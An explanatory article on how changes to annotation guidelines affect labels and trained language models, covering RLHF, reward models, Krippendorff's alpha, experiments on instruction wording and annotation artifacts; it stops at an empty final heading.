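# How changes to annotation guidelines propagate into model behaviour across training runs

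## What are annotation guidelines, and how do they reach a trained model?

Annotation guidelines are written instructions that tell people how to judge or label examples for training an AI system. For a chatbot, they might cover how long an answer should be, which requests to refuse, or what to do when a user describes symptoms. The people who apply the guidelines are called annotators, and each judgment they record, whether a category, a score or a choice between two responses, is called a label. Developers train language models on large numbers of these labels, so a single sentence in the guidelines can affect how a model answers its users. The effect of changing that sentence is hard to predict and often hard to establish afterwards.

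Guidelines often derive from a specification, or spec, which is a document describing how a developer intends its model to behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

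A model spec and a set of annotation guidelines can share text without being identical. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to use the spec as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses people would rate highly. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI called the spec "an interface, not an implementation". Its main readers are humans, and it omits training recipes and some internal policy distinctions. An annotator may therefore work from a more detailed text than the public one.

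### From a sentence to a changed answer

The rule "do not give medical advice" is shorthand for a more detailed instruction. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since replaced, tells the assistant to give the user information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and to add a concise disclaimer. In the accompanying example, a user gets dizzy and cannot see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. In the approved answer, the assistant explains that dizziness has many possible causes, names orthostatic hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing) as the typical one, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to consult a doctor. The answer marked as a violation consists only of the sentence "You have orthostatic hypotension."

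In another example under the same rule, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock. A response that does little more than decline also violates the rule, because OpenAI wants the assistant to help the user think the decision through. An annotator who had only the five-word shorthand would probably misjudge both cases. They would fail the approved dizziness answer, because "Stand up slowly" is medical advice in the everyday sense, and pass a bare refusal to the stock question.

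Part of the rule is therefore in the examples. OpenAI describes them as short pairs, usually one compliant response and one noncompliant response, often for hard prompts near a decision boundary. They also demonstrate tone and style, so they add information that the written rule doesn't contain. The approved dizziness answer is about 110 words long, and the rejected one is four. The rule doesn't mention length, but a hurried annotator could easily conclude that longer answers are better.

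Next, the developer has a model generate two responses to the same question, and an annotator labels the better one according to the guidelines. Developers could instead ask people to write the ideal response, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that this is expensive and tiring at scale, and that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at composing one. However, a comparison doesn't record the annotator's reason. If an annotator prefers response A because it avoids a diagnosis, the data contains only "A over B", as it would if A had merely been friendlier. A comparison is also relative, so when both responses diagnose the user outright, the annotator still has to choose one, and a violation enters the data as the preferred answer. Developers can recover some of the missing information by collecting additional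 labels. In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of chat models from Meta, the annotators who compared responses for safety also recorded a separate safety label.

People cannot rate every response that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response. It gives each response a single score, including responses that no annotator has seen. After training on enough comparisons in which annotators chose the cautious answer, it might give the approved dizziness answer 1.8 and the flat diagnosis −0.7 (the figures are invented, and only the gap between them matters). The reward model does not usually receive the guidelines as text, so anything it learns about the medical rule comes from patterns in the annotators' choices. If nearly all the preferred answers happened to contain "consult a doctor", it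 may reward the phrase more than the caution.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into two parts, reward modelling and fine-tuning against the reward. If training works as intended, a user who asks about dizziness now receives an explanation with a recommendation, where an earlier model would have given a diagnosis. The change also affects questions outside the labelled set, so someone asking about a limping cat may start to see disclaimers too, whether or not the rule's writer intended it.

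Before any of this, a developer normally carries out supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Guidelines matter here too, because whoever writes or selects the examples has to know what a good response looks like. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic order: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model, then optimise the language model against it. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches format and basic instruction-following, while the preference stage mainly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He adds that the preference stage often relies on a stand-in for the true objective and on noisier data. A third kind of training, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, depends much less on guidelines.

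### When annotators disagree

All of this assumes that annotators read the rule in roughly the same way. Researchers measure how far they do by inter-annotator agreement, and the simplest version is the share of cases in which two people give the same label. That share can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because people who labelled at random would then agree most of the time as well. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

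alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two annotators each judge ten responses for violations of the medical rule and disagree on two, the observed disagreement is 0.2. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty, without replacement, differ. With twelve "violation" labels and eight "no violation" labels, that is 2 × (12/20) × (8/19), or about 0.505, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.505, or 0.60. If violations are rare, alpha can be about zero with the same raw agreement.

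| | Violations common | Violations rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark a violation | 5 | 0 |
| Both mark no violation | 3 | 8 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance, so the annotators who met few violations did slightly worse than chance despite agreeing on eight cases in ten. (Ten responses are far too few for a stable estimate; a real study would use many more.)

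Alpha may be low because the guidelines are vague, because the annotators are careless, or because they understand the guidelines but differ about what counts as good advice. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. A high alpha also doesn't show that the labels match what the rule's author intended. Two annotators who both fail every answer that mentions a treatment will agree on those answers, but they will also fail the approved dizziness answer. This matters when comparing two versions of a guideline, because a rewrite can both raise agreement and change the labels.

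### Three routes for the same text

A written rule can influence a model by three routes, the oldest of which is human labelling. In another, developers give the rule to an AI grader, a language model that scores or compares responses using a written principle or a rubric (a list of scored criteria). A rubric for the dizziness question might award one point each for mentioning several possible causes, not stating a diagnosis as fact, and explaining when to see a doctor. Lambert treats AI feedback and rubrics written for individual prompts as current methods, alongside human preference data.

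A change to the guidelines takes effect more directly with a model grader than with human annotators. Nobody has to retrain a workforce, and the new wording can apply to the next batch of responses. But a hundred annotators will interpret an ambiguous phrase in different ways, and their disagreement warns the developer that the phrase is ambiguous. A single grader may interpret it the same way nearly every time, so an unintended reading can affect nearly all the labels without any disagreement to reveal it.

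The remaining route is to train the model on the text of the rule itself. In 2024, OpenAI planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the Model Spec. A later technique, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI considers such techniques helpful but "not a complete solution". With this approach, the training data includes the wording of the medical rule, and the reasons for it if the author wrote them down, whereas labels alone show only the rule's consequences. But the data may lack the individual decisions by which annotators settle what "definitive advice" means in practice. A model that can recite a rule also does not necessarily follow it.

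Developers can combine these routes. According to OpenAI, instruction-following, safety boundaries, personality and other aspects of behaviour often require different techniques. Two versions of a rule can therefore affect the same training run. If a developer updates the grader's prompt but keeps last year's human comparisons, the new text shapes some of the reward and the old text shapes the rest.

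### What counts as a change

Edits to guidelines differ in their intended effect. A clarification should leave correct labels unchanged. For example, adding "naming a likely cause is not a diagnosis" would only help annotators who had misread the medical rule. A change of rule should change labels, as would happen if the developer decided that the assistant may state a diagnosis whenever the symptoms clearly point to one. A change of presentation keeps the rule but alters the material around it, such as when the developer replaces the dizziness example with the one about stocks or places the question about medical advice after a question about politeness. Guideline writers rarely expect a change of presentation to affect anything.

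These categories describe what a change is intended to do, and its effect on the labels may differ. In its 2024 medical rule, OpenAI asked for information "without providing regulated advice", and wanted any disclaimer to state that the assistant could not give such advice and to recommend a professional as appropriate. By October 2025, OpenAI had changed "regulated advice" to "definitive advice" and accepted a disclaimer that stated the assistant is not a professional, recommended seeing one, or did both. The change looks like a clarification because the dizziness example stayed almost the same. But the approved answer in that example recommends a doctor and never mentions what the assistant cannot do, so a strict annotator could have faulted it in 2024 but not in 2025. The rule became looser for annotators who worked from its wording and stayed the same for those who worked from the example.

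Published revisions usually mix these kinds of change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false premises, added a section on capabilities and limits, removed guidance meant for older models and made some copy edits. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found many line edits and at least one formal rule change, which moved the principle on controlling side effects from the level that users cannot override to one that they can. However, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus, an AI model, judged that the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

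Readers outside a company can also mistake one kind of document for another. When OpenAI revised its usage policies on 29 October 2025, rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied any change in behaviour, and that earlier versions of the policies already included a warning about advice that requires a licence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) also described the update as more a change in wording than a ban. Usage policies govern what customers may do with the product and are not annotation guidelines, so there was little reason to expect the model to change with them.

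### Why causes are hard to isolate

It is hard to trace a model's behaviour back to a sentence in the annotation guidelines because developers rarely publish the guidelines or the resulting labels. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argued when the first Model Spec came out that contracts with data vendors often restrict the release of preference data, and that the risk and complexity of releasing a reward model outweigh the benefit to the few researchers who know how to study one. Annotators generally receive detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise, but companies do not always document or share how they then calibrate the labels across groups of people, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023).

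The other obstacle is that developers seldom change only the guidelines between two models. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected human labels in weekly batches, and as the data accumulated it trained better reward models and successive versions of the chat model. Any difference between two of those versions could come from the added data, the improved reward model, or both, whether or not the instructions changed. The Model Spec of October 2026 presents the same problem. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and is testing new training methods to teach it. If the next model handles the dizziness question differently, either the new wording or the new methods could be the reason.

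An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not yet reflect an edit. It gives other reasons why a model may not match the spec: training can accidentally teach something contrary to it, training cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones in other situations. To isolate the effect of the text, a developer would have to label the same responses under both guideline versions and train otherwise identical models on each set of labels. The developer would also have to repeat the runs enough times to know how much models differ when the guidelines stay the same.

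## How far do labels move when the instructions change?

Several research teams have had separate groups of annotators label the same items under different instructions. Survey researchers have run such comparisons for decades and know, for example, that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to machine learning in *Annotation Sensitivity*, their term for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models that learn from them.

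### The same definitions on different screens

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection and recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Everyone read a tutorial with the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. They could give each tweet one label, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Because the definitions stayed the same, the experiment tests the effect of layout, not of wording.

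| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

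Rearranging the screens changed the share of each label by about seven percentage points. The single screen produced the lowest share of both. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the two options side by side led them to dwell on the difference. The hate-speech button also came first in the list, and no group saw the buttons reversed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers also chose tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed to varying degrees, so the shifts might be smaller in an ordinary sample.

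The order of the questions had a less consistent effect. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2022), as reported by Kern and colleagues, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. In the 2023 experiment, the same reversal changed the share by only 1.4 percentage points. Fatigue may also contribute. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Results from the two layouts in which people went through all their tweets twice fit that finding, since each label was rarer on the second pass.

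To find out how much of this carries over to a trained model, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model tiny by current standards, separately on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and kept 750 for testing. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made during training) and averaged the performance scores.

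For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed with one another much better than the annotators' labels had. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels from different layouts, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions of the trained models. The likely reason is that a majority label from three people is unreliable, and two groups of three would often disagree about a tweet even with the same layout. A model learns from thousands of labels and mostly picks up patterns that recur across tweets, so an unusual label on one tweet has little influence. Training averaged away part of the difference between the datasets, but it is unclear how much of that difference came from the layouts, because Kern and colleagues don't report how well two groups agreed under the same layout.

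For offensive language, labels from the single-screen layout agreed a little less with labels from the other four layouts (0.63 to 0.66) than those four sets agreed with each other (0.70 to 0.74). The gap was wider among the models trained on these labels (0.68 to 0.75, against 0.86 to 0.90). Training seems to have averaged out much of the random scatter but not the consistent effect of the single screen, which became easier to see.

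A developer who looked only at accuracy would have noticed little of this. Kern and colleagues tested all the models against labels from the five layouts combined and measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rate on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't. The offensive-language models scored between 0.77 and 0.80, and the hate-speech models between 0.68 and 0.70. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout. On a second performance measure, the layout used for the test labels affected scores more than the layout used for the training labels. Revising the instructions for test labels can therefore change the score of an unchanged model.

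### Changing what annotators look for

Other researchers have varied the guideline text itself. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, compared four guidelines for finding arguments in online debates, taken from published datasets with very similar aims. The loosest guideline accepted any opinionated claim, another required the sentence to support or oppose the topic, a third also required evidence or reasoning, and the strictest accepted only evidence. The researchers adapted the guidelines to work on the same 600 sentences, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They then randomly assigned each of 1,013 people to one guideline, with equal numbers of women and men and of liberals and conservatives.

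One of the sentences was "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10." Four people labelled it under each guideline, one from each combination of gender and politics. Three of the four accepted it under the loosest guideline, and three accepted it under the guideline that required support or opposition. Two accepted it when they had to find evidence or reasoning, and nobody did under the strictest guideline. A dataset built with any of these guidelines might be called "arguments about the minimum wage", but whether it should include this sentence depends on the guideline. Across all 600 sentences, the strictest guideline produced the lowest share of positive labels in every demographic group.

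The choice of guideline also affected how much groups of annotators differed. Under the loosest guideline, Jakobsen and colleagues found no significant differences by politics, gender or age. Under the other three, conservatives and men labelled more sentences as arguments, and conservative men labelled the most. The effect of a new guideline can depend on who applies it, so a developer who changes the guideline and the workforce at the same time can't separate their effects.

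Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT on the sentences about one topic and tested it on those about the other. Performance differed significantly between most pairs of guidelines. The average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.71 with the guideline that required evidence or reasoning and 0.48 with the strictest. F1 combines the share of true arguments that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. It tends to fall when positive labels become rarer, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the strictest guideline was harder to learn.

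The pilot study by Jakobsen and colleagues suggests that training can also widen the differences in labels that guidelines produce. The average share of positive labels ranged from about 50% under the strictest guideline to 64% under the one that required evidence or reasoning. When models trained on the cloning sentences labelled the minimum-wage sentences, the share of positive predictions ranged from 26% to 67%. One possible explanation is that a classifier outputs whichever label it assigns the higher probability. If a new guideline reduces the share of annotators who accept a certain kind of sentence from 55% to 45%, a classifier that has learned those proportions will switch from accepting all such sentences to rejecting all of them. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups were very uneven. One person supplied all 600 labels for one group, and Jakobsen and colleagues warn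 against reading much into the results.

In a more recent experiment, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*) varied the content of definitions separately from their length. They asked 354 people to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, they wrote three definitions that targeted different things, each in a short and a long version, and randomly assigned one to each person. Each person rated six articles from a set of 300.

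Ratings of "linguistic bias" shifted most. For the same articles under the same heading, the average was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. That is a difference of 0.8 of a point, compared with at most about 0.3 for gender bias and about 0.2 for political bias and bias by missing context. Articles with middling ratings generally shifted more than clear-cut ones, and ratings from the four language models that Wessel and colleagues also tested mostly shifted further than people's did.

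Individual ratings varied even more. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, and for linguistic bias Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17. The effect of a definition is therefore visible in averages over many labels, but the definition an annotator had read can't be inferred from a single rating. Annotators also rated all 24 definitions as about equally clear, so a developer who asked them whether the instructions made sense would not have learned that the definitions were measuring different things.

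Shah, Sirts and Pfahl (2018), in *The Impact of Annotation Guidelines and Annotated Data on Extracting App Features*, offer weaker evidence, but on a question the other studies leave open. They trained models to find phrases in app reviews that name app features. Instead of having the reviews relabelled, they simulated stricter guidelines by editing the existing labels, for example by deleting every "feature" that contained no noun or was longer than three words. The models' overall performance stayed the same, but the phrases they extracted were less noisy and, in the researchers' judgment, more useful to developers. A performance score can stay level while the output changes because it compares the output with labels made under some version of the guidelines.

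Shah and colleagues' comparison of two real guidelines is harder to interpret because the guidelines applied to different reviews. When two students independently followed the same guideline, their labels overlapped so little (0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1) that the researchers treated them as separate datasets.

### Longer text, pictures and examples

Longer definitions had little effect on the ratings in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues. They added detail and examples without changing what was being rated, and made no significant difference for three of the four kinds of bias. For linguistic bias, they raised the average rating by about a quarter of a point. However, they contained no edge cases or counterexamples, which a developer would usually add to a guideline that isn't working.

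Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, did include such cases. They asked annotators to outline surgical instruments in frames from videos of operations. The minimal instructions had 168 words. The extended text had 446 and included counterexamples and uncommon situations, such as writing that covers part of the image. A third version added pictures. The researchers hired 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used only one version. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each supplied four annotations of every frame under every version, so 234 frames yielded 14,040 annotated images.

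This task has trusted reference outlines, so labels can be checked for errors as well as compared with each other. Rädsch and colleagues counted a severe error when an annotation missed at least one instrument completely. The extended text led to almost the same number of severe errors as the minimal text, with a median change of +0.4% across the five suppliers. Adding the pictures then reduced severe errors for every supplier, by 14% to 52%. Most of the improvement was on difficult images. The pictures did not help annotators outline an instrument more accurately once they had found it.

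In a separate survey, professional annotators had said they expected both longer descriptions and pictures to help, but in the experiment only the illustrated version did. That version also had more words than the extended text (961 against 446), so the additional words may explain some of the benefit. The researchers also ran the three versions one after another, with breaks of at least ten days, instead of assigning annotators to them at random. The type of annotator had a larger effect than any of the instructions. A professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker, whereas the illustrated instructions lowered the odds to 0.37 times those under the minimal text.

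Precise wording can affect labels in a way that length does not. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked workers to mark the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, using seven different instructions. Four were near-synonyms, under which workers marked "words" or "parts" of the text that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. The fifth gave workers a test, which was to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The other two kept one of the four vague instructions but added sample annotations of either isolated words or whole phrases.

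| Instruction | Share of words marked, film reviews | Share of words marked, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four near-synonyms | 29–38% | 30–43% |
| Would removing the word lower your confidence? | 21% | 20% |
| Examples with isolated words | 36% | 33% |
| Examples with whole phrases | 45% | 38% |

The removal test produced the shortest annotations on both kinds of text. Swapping near-synonyms had no consistent effect. Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" lowered the share in one pair of instructions for film reviews and raised it in the other. Differences of this size may be little more than chance, so they are a useful baseline for judging the other differences in the table.

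Chiang and Lee conclude that the examples steered workers towards shorter or longer annotations. That is plausible, since workers shown the phrase examples marked more words on both kinds of text. But the gap between the two sets of examples was nine points for reviews and five for questions, no wider than the gaps among the near-synonyms. The removal test also produced the best agreement between workers on the film reviews, and examples did not improve agreement there. Most of the patterns in agreement did not hold for the questions.

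### Telling annotators about dialect

Instructions can also give annotators more information about an item without changing the definition. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, after finding that annotators of two widely used datasets had disproportionately labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. They trained a classifier on one of these datasets, which Kern and colleagues later drew on. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

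Sap and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets to three groups of Mechanical Turk workers. The first, a control group, received ordinary instructions. The second saw each tweet's likely dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race. Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them personally and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

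| African American English tweets rated "yes" | Control | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of extra information significantly lowered workers' ratings of how offensive the tweets were to anyone. Only the instruction about race significantly affected their ratings of how offensive the tweets were to themselves. The choice of question mattered even more. In the control group, the same people rated the same tweets, and asking about "anyone" instead of "you" raised the share of "yes" answers by almost 16 percentage points.

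The lower share isn't necessarily more accurate. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new instructions would have reduced the 46.3% error rate.

### Which changes moved labels most?

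Percentages and points on a rating scale aren't directly comparable, but researchers can put them on a roughly common footing. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The equivalent for two percentages is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The fall from 42.5% to 30.1% in the dialect experiment gives an h of 1.42 − 1.16, or 0.26. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

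| What changed | Experiment | Largest shift | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "linguistic bias" means | Wessel and colleagues | 3.77 to 2.97 (scale of 1 to 6) | 0.53 |
| "Offensive to anyone" or "to you" | Sap and colleagues | 42.5% to 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Instruction to consider the author's race | Sap and colleagues | 42.5% to 30.1% | 0.26 |
| Length of the definition of linguistic bias | Wessel and colleagues | 3.24 to 3.50 (scale of 1 to 6) | 0.16 |
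| Screen layout, offensive language | Kern and colleagues | 51.6% to 59.0% | 0.15 |
| Screen layout, hate speech | Kern and colleagues | 26.8% to 33.5% | 0.15 |
| What "political bias" means | Wessel and colleagues | 0.19 of a point | 0.12 |

Changing what annotators had to judge moved labels most, though not always, since the three definitions of political bias gave nearly the same results. Extra information about the author had the next largest effect. Layout and length had small effects, but a change in layout shifted labels as much as some changes in meaning did. The pictures in the surgical instructions probably also had one of the larger effects. A standard conversion of their odds ratio gives an effect of about 0.55, but that ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between annotators and images, which tends to make the ratio larger than one calculated from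 the raw counts.

The ranking is rough because the tasks differ. Most rows also show the largest of several comparisons, so a typical change of the same kind would move labels less. The experiments by Kern, Jakobsen and Wessel and their colleagues are the most reliable evidence of cause and effect because the instructions were assigned at random.

None of these experiments involved choices between two chatbot responses, the labels used to train a reward model. Such choices may be less sensitive than ratings to some changes. Suppose a revised medical rule makes annotators stricter about disclaimers. If both answers to the question about dizziness lack a disclaimer, both look worse and the preferred answer probably stays the same, but if only one lacks it, the preference may flip. The effect of a new guideline on preference data would then depend largely on how often the two responses differ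 on the point that changed, which a developer can estimate only from its own pairs of responses.

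## What do models learn from guidelines besides the intended rule?

A model trained on labels can learn any pattern that helps predict them, including annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come only from how people collected the data. Some artifacts begin in the guidelines, when an instruction suggests a shortcut or shows an example. Annotators copy the pattern, often because it saves time, and the model learns to associate it with a certain label. The developer then tests the model on data collected under the same guidelines, where the pattern also holds, so the model scores well and the test doesn't reveal the fault.

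The best-known case involves the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs from 2015. Given the first sentence, a model has to decide whether the second is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). To build the corpus, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and had them write one new sentence for each label. The guidelines contained this example:

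| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Caption | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. The correct label depends on the caption, so the classifier should have done little better than guessing. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied texts, it labelled about 53% correctly, compared with a baseline of 35%.

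Certain words helped predict the labels. "Outdoors" and "animal", which both appear in the guideline example, were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Neutral sentences often added a purpose, as the example does with the stick. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing most of what people do in photos. Length also helped predict the label. About half of the sentences with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

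Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they had no comparison group that wrote without seeing it. Workers may also have used "outdoors" because it is a natural word for describing photos. The example contains no negation, so the workers' use of negation as a shortcut must have come from elsewhere.

To see how much the shortcuts helped full models, the researchers divided the test set into "easy" items, which the classifier had solved without the caption, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The model had learned much of the real task, since 72.7% is far above chance, but its overall score overstated how well it could do that task.

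Removing an artifact afterwards is difficult. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailments and neutral sentences, so it becomes a clue to those labels. A newer approach gives less weight in training to examples that a model can solve from half the input. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still predict contradictions in SNLI, and that leaving out the reweighting lowered accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points. But accuracy on SNLI is a poor measure of the benefit, because a model that relies on the shortcuts also does well there.

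### Do annotators copy the examples?

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for signs that workers had copied the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 datasets, mostly of questions written by paid workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording in the instructions' examples and searched the collected data for it. On average, that wording appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the data. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples asked for a name, as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

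These averages don't prove copying, because several of the patterns are as broad as "What is" or "What did", and many science questions would begin that way whatever the instructions contained. Parmar and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions using the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples.

| Wording | Without examples | With examples |
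|---|---|---|
| "How long" (questions about duration) | 38% | 68% |
| "What is the name" (questions about references) | 8% | 32% |

Only ten students took part, so the percentages are rough, but the examples seem to have narrowed what they wrote. Even without examples, the students used "how long" in more than a third of the duration questions, so part of the pattern in the original dataset probably comes from the task itself.

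The researchers then trained a smaller and a larger version of two language models, T5 and BART. The table shows how much lower each model's F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) was on test questions without the common wording than on questions with it. The figures are averages over the six datasets on which all four models were tested.

| Model | Trained only on questions with the common wording | Trained on all questions |
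|---|---|---|
| T5, smaller | 9 points lower | 5 points lower |
| T5, larger | 4 points lower | 1 point lower |
| BART, smaller | 13 points lower | 5 points lower |
| BART, larger | 11 points lower | 5 points lower |

The unusual questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. But the gap shrank for every model once the training data included such questions, so the models had at least partly adapted to the wording. Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to these patterns. That holds for T5 but barely for BART, and all four models are very small by current standards.

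Language models that write training data can leave artifacts in it too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had them write new sentences for a third of the training captions. Classifiers given only these sentences predicted the label correctly in 86% to 96% of cases, compared with 72% for the sentences people had written. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions.

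Many of the words that predicted the labels, including "couch" for Mistral's contradictions, appeared in the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied them from the prompt, though they did not test a prompt without the example. A classifier trained on the human sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on other human ones (72%), so the two sets had similar patterns. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied text.

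### When the model learns the annotator

Annotators also bring habits that the guidelines never mention. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a small group of people had written most of the text. Adding each writer's identity to BERT's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. An increase of 1.7 points on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8 for a person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

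Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it hadn't seen in training. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results for the other datasets were mixed. The new writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data and tested BERT on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets, which suggests that the main problem had been the writers' unfamiliar habits. Accuracy changed little on MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 people.

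A developer who hires new annotators for a revised guideline may change the model even if the revision itself has no effect. This problem should be smaller when many annotators contribute evenly to a large dataset.

### Artifacts in preference data

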